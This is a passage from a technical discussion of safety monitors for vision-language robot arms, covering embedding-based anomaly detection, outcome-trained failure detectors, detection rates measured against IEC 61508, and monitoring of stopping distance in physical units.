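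A vision-language backbone has no specified behaviour under abnormal input, but a monitor makes it possible to specify one. An engineer can verify the requirement "If the Mahalanobis distance exceeds h, the arm shall stop within 0.2 seconds" by feeding in unusual images and timing the stop. SMIRK's anomaly detector has a similar role for its pedestrian detector.

The limit h does not define what a correct embedding is. If the backbone misses a glass mug, its embeddings may closely resemble those of an empty table. The monitor would then accept the wrong embeddings because an empty table is a familiar scene. It might also stop the robot because of a new tablecloth that the backbone represents well.

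Detectors trained on outcomes have a different weakness, because their labels record whether the task failed, not whether anyone was at risk. Fan and colleagues found that even policies that usually succeed often break safety limits, so a detector trained on data from such policies would learn to treat many unsafe successes as normal.

Even for task failures, current detection rates are too low for a safety function. The lowest integrity level in IEC 61508 allows a protective function that acts only on demand to fail on fewer than 10% of demands. At 5% false alarms, the best monitor in the table missed 23% of failures, and many of its alarms came late. VLA-TuG adds only about 0.1 milliseconds of computing time per check, but the backbone produces new embeddings only once per action chunk, which was every 0.4 seconds in those simulations. An arm moving at 0.25 metres per second travels 10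 centimetres in that time.

Monitors are better justified when they check a condition stated in physical units. For the stopping-distance contract, a depth camera could measure the distance to a visible person, and the monitor could stop the arm whenever the readout from the embeddings exceeded that measurement by more than 0.20 metres minus an allowance for camera error. If the camera is reliable enough for this, the robot could also brake directly on its measurement, without the embeddings. Recording the comparison would still be useful, because it would show how often the backbone breaks the contract in real kitchens.
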